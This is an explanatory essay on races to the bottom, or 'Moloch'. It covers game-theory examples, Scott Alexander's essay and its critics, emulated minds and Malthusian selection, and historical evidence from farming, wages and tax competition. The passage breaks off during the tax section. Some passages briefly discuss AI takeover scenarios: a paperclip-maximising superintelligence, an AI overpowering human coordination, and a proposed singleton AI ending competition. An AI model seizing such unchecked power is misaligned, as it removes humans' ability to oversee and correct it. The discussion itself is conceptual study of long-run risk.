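# Races to the bottom in the long-run future: Moloch, brain emulations and economic selection

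## What is a race to the bottom, and how could one shape the far future?

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each party gives up something it values to keep up with the others, until all have given it up and none is ahead. The phrase most often describes governments that cut taxes and loosen regulations to attract business. In a small literature, economists and philosophers apply the same idea to the whole future of civilisation. They ask whether competition among people, firms, states or machines would, given enough time, strip away leisure, safety, kindness and perhaps consciousness, because these do not help their holders win. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) named this tendency Moloch, a name he took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

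Most discussion of bad futures concerns human extinction, a lasting dictatorship or a takeover by artificial intelligence (AI) with hostile goals. Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, gave roughly that list in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* and argued that it omits another possibility. Powerful and intelligent agents might survive with no tyrant over them, and the world might still end up in a state that almost none of them would have chosen.

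### The prisoner's dilemma and the multipolar trap

The simplest model of such a result is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In the story behind the name, two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can shorten their own sentence by informing on the other. If both inform, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

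Grant applications are a better example here because the players' losses are easier to see. Alignment Forum's *Moloch*, an encyclopedia entry on a website for AI safety research, describes scientists who spend more and more time on applications just to keep up with one another. Suppose Ana and Boris compete for one grant worth 10 units. A short application takes 1 unit of research time and a long one takes 4. A long application always beats a short one, and two of equal length have even odds. Each cell below gives Ana's expected gain minus the time she spent, then the same for Boris.

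| | Boris writes a short one | Boris writes a long one |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana writes a short one** | 4, 4 | −1, 6 |
| **Ana writes a long one** | 6, −1 | 1, 1 |

Ana does better with a long application whatever Boris does. She gets 6 units instead of 4 if his is short, and 1 instead of −1 if his is long. Boris faces the same payoffs, so both write long applications and end with 1 unit each, when two short ones would have left them with 4 each. Their chances of winning are the same as they would have been with short applications, but each has lost 3 units of research time. This is a Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither player can do better by changing only their own choice.

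The extra pages are wasteful only if they do nothing except improve an applicant's ranking. If longer applications led to better research, the competition might be worthwhile, and plenty of ordinary competition is useful in this way.

The prospect of meeting again also changes the incentives. Suppose Ana and Boris compete every year, and each begins with a short application and then copies whatever the other did last time, a strategy called tit-for-tat. While both write short applications, each earns 4 units a year. Switching to a long one earns 6 units the first year, then 1 a year for as long as both write long ones. Switching is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of another round is below 40%. Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because if both write long applications every year, neither gains by being the first to stop. Beren Millidge (2026), in *When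 Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, bases a hopeful view of the future partly on repeated interaction, but slightly overstates its effect by calling cooperation the best strategy when agents meet repeatedly.

The problem gets harder with many players. Suppose 100 scientists compete for 50 such grants. If all write short applications, each expects 4 units, as before. A scientist who switches to a long application is sure of a grant and gains 2 units. The other 99 lose 5 units in total, or about a twentieth of a unit each, which hardly anyone would notice and nobody would find worth punishing. However many have already switched, the next scientist does better by switching too, so the process stops only when all 100 write long applications and expect 1 unit each. If everyone promised to write short applications, the promise would not hold by itself, because each scientist would still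 gain by breaking it.

This is a multipolar trap, a situation in which several independent actors each make their own best move and end up with a result they all dislike. The competition is negative-sum, meaning that it leaves every participant worse off than some available agreement would. A funder with the power to impose a page limit could quickly end the competition, which the scientists cannot do by acting individually.

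### Adaptation and replacement

Ana and Boris changed their behaviour because they saw what would happen if they did not. Competition can also change a population in which no individual changes. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) mentions both routes in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*. Agents may deliberately work out better strategies, or they may simply vary, after which some variants spread and others die out. The second route is selection, in which traits that help their holders survive, grow or copy themselves become common, whether or not anyone chose them.

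The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect in North America, illustrate how selection can change a population without anyone intending it. They oppose birth control and have averaged about nine children per family. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people in a closed valley belong to a sect like this, and the other 990 have two surviving children per couple. The sect grows 4.5 times larger each generation, while the rest of the population stays the same size. Counting only the current generation, the sect has about 910 members after three generations. After four, it has about 4,100 and makes up four-fifths of the valley, without having converted anyone or tried to outnumber the others.

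This arithmetic assumes that children keep their parents' ways. If only one child in five stays in the sect, the multiplier drops from 4.5 to 0.9 and the sect shrinks despite its large families. Selection acts on traits that pass reliably from one generation to the next, but human values are often passed on only weakly.

Adaptation and replacement can happen at the same time. Assadi (2023), in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes how both occurred as farming spread. Farmers got more food from each piece of land, so their numbers grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to migrate, adapt by taking up farming themselves, or die and be replaced by farmers.

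Scientists caught in the grant race still want their research time back and would welcome an enforceable limit. When competition instead works by replacing people, the survivors may be content, because those who minded have left no successors. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen beforehand. A future can therefore meet this definition even if the people who eventually live in it are satisfied.

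### Copyable minds and the return of Malthus

Human generations are long, which gives laws and customs time to respond to selection. Much of the literature therefore focuses on whole-brain emulation, a hypothetical technology that would remove this delay. An emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Older texts call it an upload.

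Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, outlines how engineers might make a brain emulation. They would freeze a brain, cut it into thin slices and scan each slice at high resolution. Software would then assemble the scans into a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and the strength of each connection. Combined with a model of how each type of component behaves, the map would run as a program on a powerful enough computer.

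No one would need to understand how the brain produces thought to build an em. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares the task to porting software, where a programmer moves a program to a new machine knowing the language it is written in but not how it works. Copying matters most for the economics. An em's owner, or the em itself, could read out its state and write it into a second machine, and the copy would start work at once, with no childhood or training. Hanson assumed that emulation would arrive before human-level AI. Progress in AI has since made that order look doubtful, but the argument about copying applies to any software that can do a person's work, and Assadi speaks more broadly of digital minds.

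Fast copying matters because of an argument Thomas Robert Malthus made about population and wages. He held that when workers' incomes rise, more of their children survive, and the larger workforce then drives wages down again. An economy is Malthusian when its population grows until average income falls to subsistence. A subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping a worker going, which for an em is mainly the cost of its hardware. As Bostrom points out, Malthus was less gloomy than his reputation. In the second edition of his essay on population, from 1803, he called the prospects for easing the problem "far from being entirely disheartening".

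Average income has risen over the last two centuries, apparently refuting Malthus, because the economy has grown faster than the population. Bostrom thinks this depends on two facts that could change. People today want far fewer children than they could support, and human reproduction is slow. A population of freely copying uploads might double in days. If it doubled every week, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten weeks, and the economy would have to grow as much just to keep average income level. Settling space would not help for long, even at the speed of light. The region within reach would expand as a sphere, so the resources gained each year would grow roughly with the square of the time elapsed. Any steady doubling of the population would eventually outpace that.

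Assadi adds two reasons why competition might intensify later even without ems. First, if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and further population growth would then reduce it. Second, technology has been changing so quickly that no set of institutions has had time to displace its rivals before conditions changed again. If invention slowed, the most competitive institutions would have that time. Hanson calls the present the "dreamtime", a temporary period of plenty in which people can hold beliefs and follow customs that don't help them survive. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that population will keep growing, which Assadi accepts in the interview is open to debate, both for human fertility and for digital minds.

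One possible way out of a race to the bottom is a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It need not be a government; a permanent alliance with no outside rivals would qualify. If only one country or colony restrains competition within its borders, it may still have to compete with others. One that protects leisure at some cost to its output loses ground to those that do not. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could reliably control evolution.

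### How the idea developed

Malthus published the first version of his essay in 1798. The modern argument begins with Hanson's 1994 paper on uploads in the magazine *Extropy*, which linked cheap copying to falling wages and the selection of values. Hanson still expected total wealth to rise and thought almost everyone could gain. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied selection to interstellar settlement, reasoning that the settlers at the frontier would eventually be those whose habits carried them outward fastest.

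Bostrom used this material in a 2004 paper to warn that everything people value could be lost. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson argued that the character of future settlers depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Alexander's July 2014 essay brought the idea to far more readers and connected it to everyday failures of coordination. Hanson then devoted a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), to a society of emulations in which the world economy may double every few weeks.

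Assadi's paper is the most systematic treatment of whether anything could stop the process. It appeared on PhilPapers on 13 June 2023, and the podcast discussion followed that July. Carlsmith gave his talk in San Francisco in July 2025. Millidge replied to the pessimists at a workshop in San Diego on 3 December 2025 and published the transcript in January 2026.

These writers draw on one another's work. Bostrom cites Hanson's 1994 and 1998 papers, Hanson thanks Bostrom for comments on the 1998 paper, Assadi cites both of them and Alexander, and Millidge starts from Alexander's essay. Their agreement on the outline of the problem is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently.

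### The claim in its general form

Stripped of its particular scenarios, the long-run argument runs as follows.

1. Competition among independent actors continues for a very long time.
2. Technology removes the limits that now soften it, such as slow reproduction and minds that nobody can redesign.
3. Actors differ in how much they spend on things other than competing, or can change how much they spend, and their successors inherit the difference.
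4. Some of what people value uses up resources and brings no competitive return.
5. So what does not help in competing becomes rare or disappears.

Each premise can fail independently of the others. A world government, strong agreements between states or a large defensive advantage (where holding territory requires far fewer resources than seizing it) could end or weaken the competition, though with drawbacks that need to be weighed. How far technology would remove the present limits depends partly on the wages of copyable workers and the physics of settling space. Copied minds would inherit values far more exactly than the children of a sect do, though a copy can still change with experience.

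The fourth premise is the most disputed. Bostrom imagines uploads that hire outside modules to do their arithmetic, then their language processing, and finally their decision-making, until the economy is busy and very rich but contains no conscious beings. Millidge answers that affection, curiosity and fairness came out of fierce competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals who do not. History and the present conduct of AI developers offer some evidence on which tendency is stronger. Bostrom makes no forecast and argues only that past progress is not a good reason to be confident about the future.

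The conclusion covers two outcomes. Agents who care about more than competing might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive without declining in number while their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks towards nothing. Bostrom counts both as disasters, because even in the milder case the competitors use space, sunlight and matter that others would have put to better use. A reader who cares more that good lives continue somewhere than about how much of the universe they fill will find the milder outcome much easier to accept.

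## How does Scott Alexander argue that competition destroys whatever it does not reward?

Alexander published *Meditations on Moloch* on his blog on 30 July 2014. Much of it is literary. He quotes Ginsberg's poem throughout and describes something like a mystical vision on a Las Vegas rooftop. But the essay also makes an orderly argument, which starts from a question he finds in the poem: if everyone hates the way society works, who keeps it going? Alexander answers that nobody does, because people are responding to incentives that no one designed. He gives those incentives a demon's name to emphasize how little they resemble an agent with a plan.

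Alexander's opening example, which builds on a remark of Bostrom's, is a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. All the citizens hate this, but nobody dares to stop first. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a point-by-point reply by a libertarian blogger, offers a way out. Someone could confide in their family over dinner, the family could agree that the rules are senseless, and the agreement could spread from household to household until nobody was willing to do the killing.

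That would work if people trusted their relatives enough to speak. The country has two stable states, one in which everyone expects enforcement and one in which nobody does, and its citizens only need to learn that the others also want to switch. Many of the examples that follow are harder to solve, because everyone already knows what everyone else wants and knowing it doesn't help.

### The fourteen examples

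Alexander lists fourteen traps and divides them into ten where competition is fierce enough to destroy everything it does not reward and four where it is weaker and only wastes resources. The traps also fall into three groups according to what keeps them going.

| What keeps the trap going | Examples |
|---|---|
| Each player's next move pays, even though all can see where it leads | Prisoner's dilemma, dollar auctions, fish farms, second jobs taken to outbid other families for houses near good schools, arms races, tax competition |
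| Those who decline to compete fail or leave fewer successors | Rats on an island, sweatshops, farming, cancer |
| Nobody inside an institution gains by reforming it alone | College degrees as a signal to employers, poor statistical methods in science, subsidies to corporations, the US Congress |

The dollar auction is the least convincing of Alexander's examples. People bid for a dollar bill, but the runner-up must also pay their bid, so each keeps bidding higher to avoid losing what they have already offered. Nintil replies that one person explaining the rules would be enough to make everyone leave, which seems right.

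Alexander's clearest example of replacement is a group of rats. A few of them land on an island full of food and spend their spare time on art. They breed until there are ten thousand, the most the island can feed, and from then on some of each generation die. A sect that gives up art to forage loses slightly fewer members, so its share grows until no rat makes art at all. Nintil objects that Malthus's own model predicts only that births come to equal deaths, and that the loss of art is an addition. That is correct, but the loss follows from ordinary selection among the rats.

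The story leaves out how long this takes. If the foragers begin as 1% of the rats and raise 5% more surviving young per generation than the artists do, they need about 190 generations to reach 99%. For humans, that would be nearly five thousand years, and conditions would be unlikely to stay fixed for that long.

### The fish farms

Alexander's argument relies on the fish-farm story more than on any other example. Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), a reprint on his blog of an older text against free-market libertarianism, gives the fullest version. A thousand identical fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each produces waste that costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. When all thousand farms pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month.

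| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without one | Total for the lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

The first farmer to switch off his filter, whom Alexander calls Steve, saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299. The other 999 farmers lose $1 each. As with the grant applications, the sums are the same for each farmer who follows, so everyone's earnings can fall to zero. Until 300 filters are off, every farmer without one still earns more than the $700 he would earn if everyone filtered.

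By the time 400 filters are off, Steve is earning $600 and goes round the lake proposing a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who now earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and others start switching off their filters again. Dividing the lake into private plots would not help, because waste drifts across the boundaries. In the Slate Star Codex version, the solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten force against anyone without a filter.

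Nintil thinks such results depend on assuming that people are 100% selfish, and would change if people were only 95% selfish. In the fish farm example, suppose 95% selfish means that each farmer values a dollar in another farmer's pocket at five cents. Switching off the filter still gains the farmer $299, and the $999 of harm to the others counts for only about $50, so the farmer switches it off anyway. A farmer would have to value other people's dollars at about 30 cents each to keep it running. In general, the threshold is the defector's gain divided by everyone else's loss, so a little kindness is enough in some traps but far too little in others.

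Kindness may do more good indirectly, by making people willing to set up rules and punish those who break them. Nintil points out that even real prisoners often cooperate when researchers have them play the prisoner's dilemma. The hosts of the podcast Very Bad Wizards similarly asked whether the essay's picture of human nature ignores the work of Joe Henrich, who studies how cultures evolve, and the economist Robert Frank.

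Another of Nintil's answers, which depends less on human nature, is a contract that binds the farmers only if all thousand sign it. A court fines anyone who later switches off their filter. Mike can no longer let the others sign and then opt out, because no one is bound without his signature. He gets $700 if he signs and nothing if he refuses.

This works in theory, but it gives every farmer a veto, so any of them could demand payment for signing. Nintil allows for this and notes that such payments leave the lake's total profit unchanged. But each of the others would pay up to $700 to save the deal, so a single holdout could claim nearly the whole $700,000, and if several farmers try it the deal may collapse. A pact that took effect with 301 signatures would remove the veto, and 301 filters are just enough to leave the signatories better off than they would be with none. They would earn $1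 a month each, while the 699 farmers outside the pact would earn $301. As evidence that people seldom make such agreements in time, Alexander cites the northern cod fishery off Canada. According to Slate Star Codex, fishermen there heard the warnings but kept fishing until the stock collapsed.

Alexander treats any agreement with an enforcer as a small government. Nintil prefers the term governance, which can be small and specific, with several bodies working side by side. For the fish farmers, the difference is mostly verbal, since both writers accept that somebody must be able to fine Mike. The difference matters much more when the competitors are sovereign states or distant colonies with no court above them.

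### From the examples to a general rule

Alexander concludes that when a competition rewards X, someone eventually finds an opportunity to get more X by giving up something else of value. He writes of this opportunity, "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." Once all the survivors have made the trade, none is ahead, and someone finds something else to give up for more X.

Game theory supports the claim that competitors will make one such trade, provided that X is valuable only for getting ahead of rivals, the trade yields more X, and nobody can enforce a limit. The larger claim, that the trades continue until nothing is left to give up, is a forecast. It assumes that new opportunities to trade will keep arriving and that competition will stay fierce enough to force everyone to take them.

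Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, disputes that competition is as fierce as Alexander suggests. He traces the despair to an instinct that if people can sacrifice something to become more competitive, they must, because otherwise a rival will. People who reason this way assume something close to perfect competition, in which so many sellers offer the same product that none can charge more than the rest. Most real competition is less intense. Kingdoms do not reliably expand until they break, and poisons do not keep ending up in the coffee. A firm with loyal customers or some savings can behave decently for years.

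Even a perfectly competitive market is less bleak than it sounds. It drives economic profit to zero, meaning that owners earn no more than their money and effort would bring elsewhere, but that may still be a comfortable living. Nintil adds that real competitors sometimes stop competing. PayPal's staff were working hundred-hour weeks to defeat a rival, X.com, until the two companies agreed to merge in March 2000. But two firms can do that far more easily than a thousand fish farms can, and when competitors merge, their customers may be worse off.

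Alexander later wrote about the benefits of weak competition. In the 2020 essay *Studies on Slack*, he imagined animals for which an eye has three parts, each of which requires extra food and is useless without the other two. Under fierce competition, an animal with only one part dies out before its descendants can evolve the rest. Eyes can evolve only where there is slack, meaning enough room to survive with a disadvantage, and animals with complete eyes then outcompete the rest. The fiercest competition therefore doesn't always produce the strongest competitors. This gives things with delayed benefits, such as basic research, a better chance of surviving, but it doesn't protect a value that never brings a competitive advantage.

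### Four restraints, and what technology does to them

If competition destroys whatever it does not reward, it is puzzling that life has so often improved. Alexander offers four explanations and expects technology to undermine each one. Zvi thinks the list is incomplete.

One restraint on competition is abundance. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, until others arrive and breed and the surplus runs out. Alexander thinks humanity has a similar surplus now, in the period Hanson calls the dreamtime. Minds that could copy themselves at will would quickly multiply until it was gone.

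Physical limits also restrain cruelty. A slave-owner who cut food and sleep would soon lose more in work than he gained, and force works poorly for skilled work, because an overseer cannot see how hard a philosopher is thinking. Alexander cites John Moes, a historian of slavery, who wrote that ancient owners commonly paid their slaves wages and often freed them. Moes thought the harsher system of the American South was probably inefficient. Nintil replies that the Southern system was efficient, citing the economic historian Robert Fogel and what seems to be the consensus in the field. If so, this restraint was weaker than Alexander supposed, which makes his pessimism more plausible. He expects technology to weaken it further, through drugs that replace sleep, GPS that tracks runaways, and eventually robots that need no rest.

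The need to please people also restrains competition. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will drink and offer working conditions that Ethiopians will accept, and politicians have to win votes. Alexander credits this restraint with much of the success of capitalist democracies, but he thinks it is fragile. A pesticide that raises yields but sickens coffee drinkers is profitable until someone finds out. A coffee-picking robot removes the need to please pickers, and if machines priced people out of every job, companies would no longer need to please them as customers either. Better propaganda would let parties win votes without governing well.

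Nintil expects laboratories and lawsuits to catch the pesticide, at least in rich countries, and suggests that buyers who care about the pickers could pay extra for hand-picked coffee. A calculation by Slate Star Codex casts doubt on that suggestion. In it, a company called Wanda's Widgets has a million customers who pay $100 a year each, and it makes an extra $10 million a year from a practice that horrifies all of them. Its competitor charges $150. A boycott makes the practice unprofitable only if more than 100,000 customers join. Customers can therefore be caught in a trap of their own, because even one who sincerely cares faces a certain loss of $50 and almost no chance of changing the outcome by joining.

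Alexander regards coordination as the one good reason on his list. It requires an agreement and a way to enforce it, which governments have, but so do students who shun cheats. However, the people who run coordinating institutions compete with one another for jobs and status, so the institutions contain traps of their own. Technology can help or hinder coordination. The internet helps people organise, while untraceable markets put some trade beyond the reach of any authority. Coordination also fails against an opponent with more than half of the available force, and Alexander thinks a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, would have that almost by definition.

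Alexander claims that every invention is a new opportunity to trade something away. But inventions can also remove traps. At $300 a month, a king has to make the fish farmers use their filter, but if the price fell below $1, each farmer would run one out of self-interest. We can't determine from game theory which kind of invention will be more common. Alexander's case is much stronger for copying and automation, which threaten several restraints at once, than for technology as a whole.

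### Two bad endings and a gardener

If the restraints fail, Alexander expects one of two endings. He credits the first to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for warning about superintelligence. In it, a superintelligent machine pursues some arbitrary goal, classically making paper clips, and uses up everything else to achieve it. The second comes from Hanson, who does not call it a nightmare. Emulated people compete by copying and editing themselves until they have removed art, love and perhaps finally consciousness, leaving what Bostrom calls "A Disneyland with no children."

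The two endings have different causes. A paper-clip machine that has defeated everyone is no longer competing, so continued competition cannot be what makes its world bad. Carlsmith complains that the essay merges two problems here, and Nintil similarly says that Alexander has moved from traps people know how to escape to dangers nobody yet knows how to handle. Nintil concedes that ems and superintelligence are unsolved problems and argues only that humanity is fairly safe until they arrive. The remaining disagreement is over whether we can learn much from polluted lakes and arms races about a world of copyable minds. Nintil thinks the law could restrain such minds as it restrains people now.

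Alexander rejects some other remedies before giving his own. Nick Land, a philosopher associated with the anti-democratic movement called neoreaction, recommends submitting to what he calls Gnon, the laws that punish societies when they support the weak or let their culture decay. The name is a scrambled abbreviation of "Nature and Nature's God". Alexander answers that success in evolution has nothing to do with goodness. Some wasps succeed by laying eggs in a living caterpillar, which their young then eat from the inside. Likewise, patriarchy would not be good for women just because it made a society stronger.

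He adds that compliance gains a little time at most. He also accuses Land of overlooking the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any intelligence can have almost any goal. If the thesis is true, whatever wins the competition may care about nothing of value. Very Bad Wizards asked whether the essay is too friendly to Land. Alexander accepts much of Land's description of the world but rejects his advice.

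The neoreactionary writer Warg Franklin wants to keep competition out of one well-ordered society through hierarchy and strong tradition. Alexander admires the diagnosis but thinks the plan would fail, because the society would have to spend more and more on keeping out its rivals. He sees a similar attraction in monarchy, since a king who has already won every contest doesn't have to sacrifice anything to win the next, but he admits that the king may turn out to be a Stalin. Real kings also depend on generals and officials who can desert them and, as Nintil points out, they compete with other kings, so the argument works only for a monarch of the whole world.

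Alexander ends up close to that position, but he wants a machine to rule. He wants humanity to build a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end competition permanently. He calls it a gardener, and in Bostrom's terms it would be a singleton. The plan works only if a machine that can improve itself pulls so far ahead that no rival ever catches up, and if its makers give it the right values. If several such machines arrived together, he writes, "we would be super-doomed". Nintil doubts that the lead would be so large and would rather rely on many overlapping institutions and some altruism. A separate question is whether a single power would be worse than the competition it ended.

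He will not settle for less because he believes that competition, unlike a single ruler, could never leave even one galaxy aside for human purposes. His evidence is that rats don't set aside a reserve for artists and cancer cells don't spare the lungs. But people, unlike rats and cancer cells, can make treaties and recognise property. Near the end of the essay he gives the opposing side its own god, Elua, who comes from a series of fantasy novels and stands for kindness, art and love. Alexander admits that Elua has so far outlasted stronger-looking gods, and that "No one knows exactly how."

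## Have races to the bottom happened, and what has stopped them?

Alexander's rats and fish farmers are imaginary, but real races to the bottom have happened, from the beginning of farming to present-day tax policy. Some of the losses were permanent, and others reversed without anyone planning it. In a few cases, the competitors agreed on limits and kept to them.

### The spread of farming

The oldest well-studied case is the spread of farming, which took thousands of years and eventually reached nearly everyone. Assadi argues that early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, and that most people would probably have rejected the change if they could have decided on it together. Jared Diamond called agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because no one chose it. His argument depends on the claims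 that health declined and that farmers displaced foragers, both of which archaeologists can check.

Most of the evidence on health comes from bones. Hunger and disease stunt children's growth, so adults' average height is a rough measure of their childhood health. But height also depends on genes, and the first farmers in much of Europe were migrants from Anatolia, who might have been shorter than the local foragers for reasons unrelated to health. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate the two causes using bones and DNA from 167 prehistoric Europeans. It estimated each person's height from the long bones and compared it with a genetic prediction based on modern Europeans. Relative to these predictions, early farmers were 3.82 cm shorter than the foragers who came before them.

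This evidence is suggestive but weak. Only 23 of the 167 people lived before farming, and the genetic score explained only about 8% of the differences in height. Further adjusting for ancestry reduced the gap to 2.82 cm. If farming had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time.

In many places, people were also getting shorter before they farmed. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions. Body size stayed fairly stable in the Levant and China, where people domesticated crops gradually while still hunting and gathering. In Central and Northern Europe, people grew taller around the time the ability to digest milk in adulthood was spreading. However, *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*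 cites a systematic review that found declining height in 14 analyses, covering populations on five continents. Early farming probably harmed health in many places, but not everywhere, and it was not the only thing making people shorter.

It is puzzling that anyone took up farming if it was so unpleasant. According to *Spread of the cycles*, early farmers often got fewer calories for their effort than foragers did. Foraging was the better choice where people were scarce. As numbers grew, each extra forager found less food, while there was still plenty of land to plant. Eventually, an extra hour of farming brought in more food than an extra hour of foraging. Some groups later went back to foraging.

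Farming also seems to have raised the number of births, which made going back harder. The Agta, a people of the northern Philippines, still combine foraging with some cultivation. *Demography of grandmothering* reports that settled Agta mothers, who farm more, have 7.7 children on average, compared with 6.6 for mobile mothers, who forage more. If two groups with these birth rates started out equal in size, the same share of children survived in each, and all children kept their parents' way of life, then even without any fighting the farmers would outnumber the foragers by more than twenty to one after twenty generations.

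*Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes a theory in which the extra births made early farming populations grow by 1% to 2% a year until deaths, especially of infants, caught up. By then there would usually have been too many people to go back to living by foraging.

Ancient DNA supports the claim that farmers displaced foragers, at least in Europe. *Genetic continuity, isolation, and gene flow in Stone Age Central and Eastern Europe* finds that new populations brought farming to almost every part of the continent. In Denmark, farmers replaced the foragers, and other newcomers then largely replaced the farmers, as Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues (2024) found in *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark*.

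There were exceptions. The same population persisted around the lower Dnipro, in Ukraine, for four thousand years. Farming spread gradually in the Baltic region, with little or no genetic contribution from incoming farmers, according to *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers*. *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion* reports that early Neolithic people in the Rhine–Meuse delta got 37% to 100% of their ancestry from local foragers, compared with less than 30% in most of central and western Europe. Lipson, Ringbauer and colleagues (2025) describe similar persistence in North Africa in *High continuity of forager ancestry in the Neolithic of the eastern Maghreb*. So some foragers adapted, as Assadi's account allows. DNA shows who left descendants, but not how many of the others died from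 violence, died from disease, or simply had fewer children.

The damage to health eventually reversed. Relative to the heights predicted from their genes, people in the Copper Age were 1.95 cm taller than the early farmers, and those in the Iron Age were 3.27 cm taller, though Marciniak and colleagues had only seven Iron Age skeletons. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), which covers 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe, likewise describes a gradual recovery over six thousand years. Health recovered without anyone organising it, but foraging never returned as the way most people live, so anyone who valued that life for its own sake would still count the change as a loss.

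### Population and wages before industry

If Malthus was right, better technology should have made early societies more crowded rather than richer. Ashraf and Galor (2011) built a simple model of this prediction and tested it in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*.

In the model, income per worker is y = (AX/L)^α, where A is the level of technology, X the amount of land and L the number of workers. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly crowding reduces income. Adults spend a fixed share γ of their income on children, and each child costs ρ to raise, so an adult has γy/ρ surviving children. Each child has one parent in the model, so the population is stable when every adult has one child. Setting γy/ρ equal to 1 gives y = ρ/γ. This income doesn't depend on A, so technology has no effect on income in the long run.

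Suppose raising a child takes 2 tonnes of grain and adults spend a fifth of their income on children. The population is then stable at an income of 10 tonnes. If technology doubles and α is one half, income jumps to about 14 tonnes and each adult has 1.4 children. The population grows until it has doubled and income is back to 10 tonnes. The stable income need not be close to starvation. If adults spent only a tenth of their income on children, it would be 20 tonnes.

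Testing the model is difficult because a large population may lead to more inventions. Ashraf and Galor used the time since a country's people took up farming as a stand-in for its technology. To check the effect on population, they used the number of wild plant and animal species in each region that were suitable for domestication. This number affected when farming began but presumably had no other effect on crowding thousands of years later. In the year 1500, across the 31 countries with income estimates, 1% more time since the start of farming went with 1.34% more people per square kilometre but only 0.16% more income per person. By these estimates, a country that had farmed for twice as long as another would be about two and a half times as crowded but only 12% richer.

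The effect on income was not statistically significant, but with so few countries that doesn't prove it was zero. The estimate is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 0.4%. Even a 0.4% rise is well below the central estimate for population density, which is consistent with Malthus.

A more serious problem is the quality of the population figures, most of which come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Guinnane (2021) argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that the atlas's numbers for years before 1500 are mostly guesses. McEvedy and Jones gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population in every year before 1900 because they had nothing better to go on. They also tended to infer a country's population from the kind of economy they thought it had. If they assumed that advanced farming economies were crowded, a study using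 their figures will reproduce that assumption as a finding.

Ashraf and Galor also split some of the atlas's regions into countries and gave every country in a region the same density. Three-quarters of their Western Hemisphere countries come from such splits, so they have fewer independent observations than it appears. Another study used the atlas to test whether the potato increased Old World populations. When Guinnane re-estimated it without the split-up African regions, one of its main results was no longer significant. The cross-country evidence for Malthus is therefore a good deal weaker than its statistics suggest.

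England has much better records. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) uses wages and population from 1250 to 1870 to separate the effects of crowding from those of rising productivity. As Malthus would have predicted, real wages rose substantially when plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, then fell as the population recovered. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300.

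But the process was very slow. Doubling real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and the population would still have been less than halfway back to its old level more than a century after a plague. Modest improvements in productivity could therefore keep wages well above their long-run level for centuries. Productivity began to grow in about 1600, by 2% a decade at first and by 5% a decade after 1810, which was fast enough to outpace the Malthusian pull on wages. Steam power also made land less important, which weakened the link between crowding and wages. These changes ended the Malthusian pull in England without any agreement to have fewer children.

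This is a race to the bottom only in a loose sense. Each family that had children lowered everyone else's wages a little, but the gains in output were not wasted, since they supported more people. Wage records can't show whether a larger population at the same income is worse than a smaller, richer one, because that is a moral question.

### Taxes on companies

Tax competition more closely resembles the standard picture of a race to the bottom. The Tax Foundation, an American research group, calculates that the average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to about 23.5% in 2024. In *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008), Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999 and found that governments responded to one another's rates.

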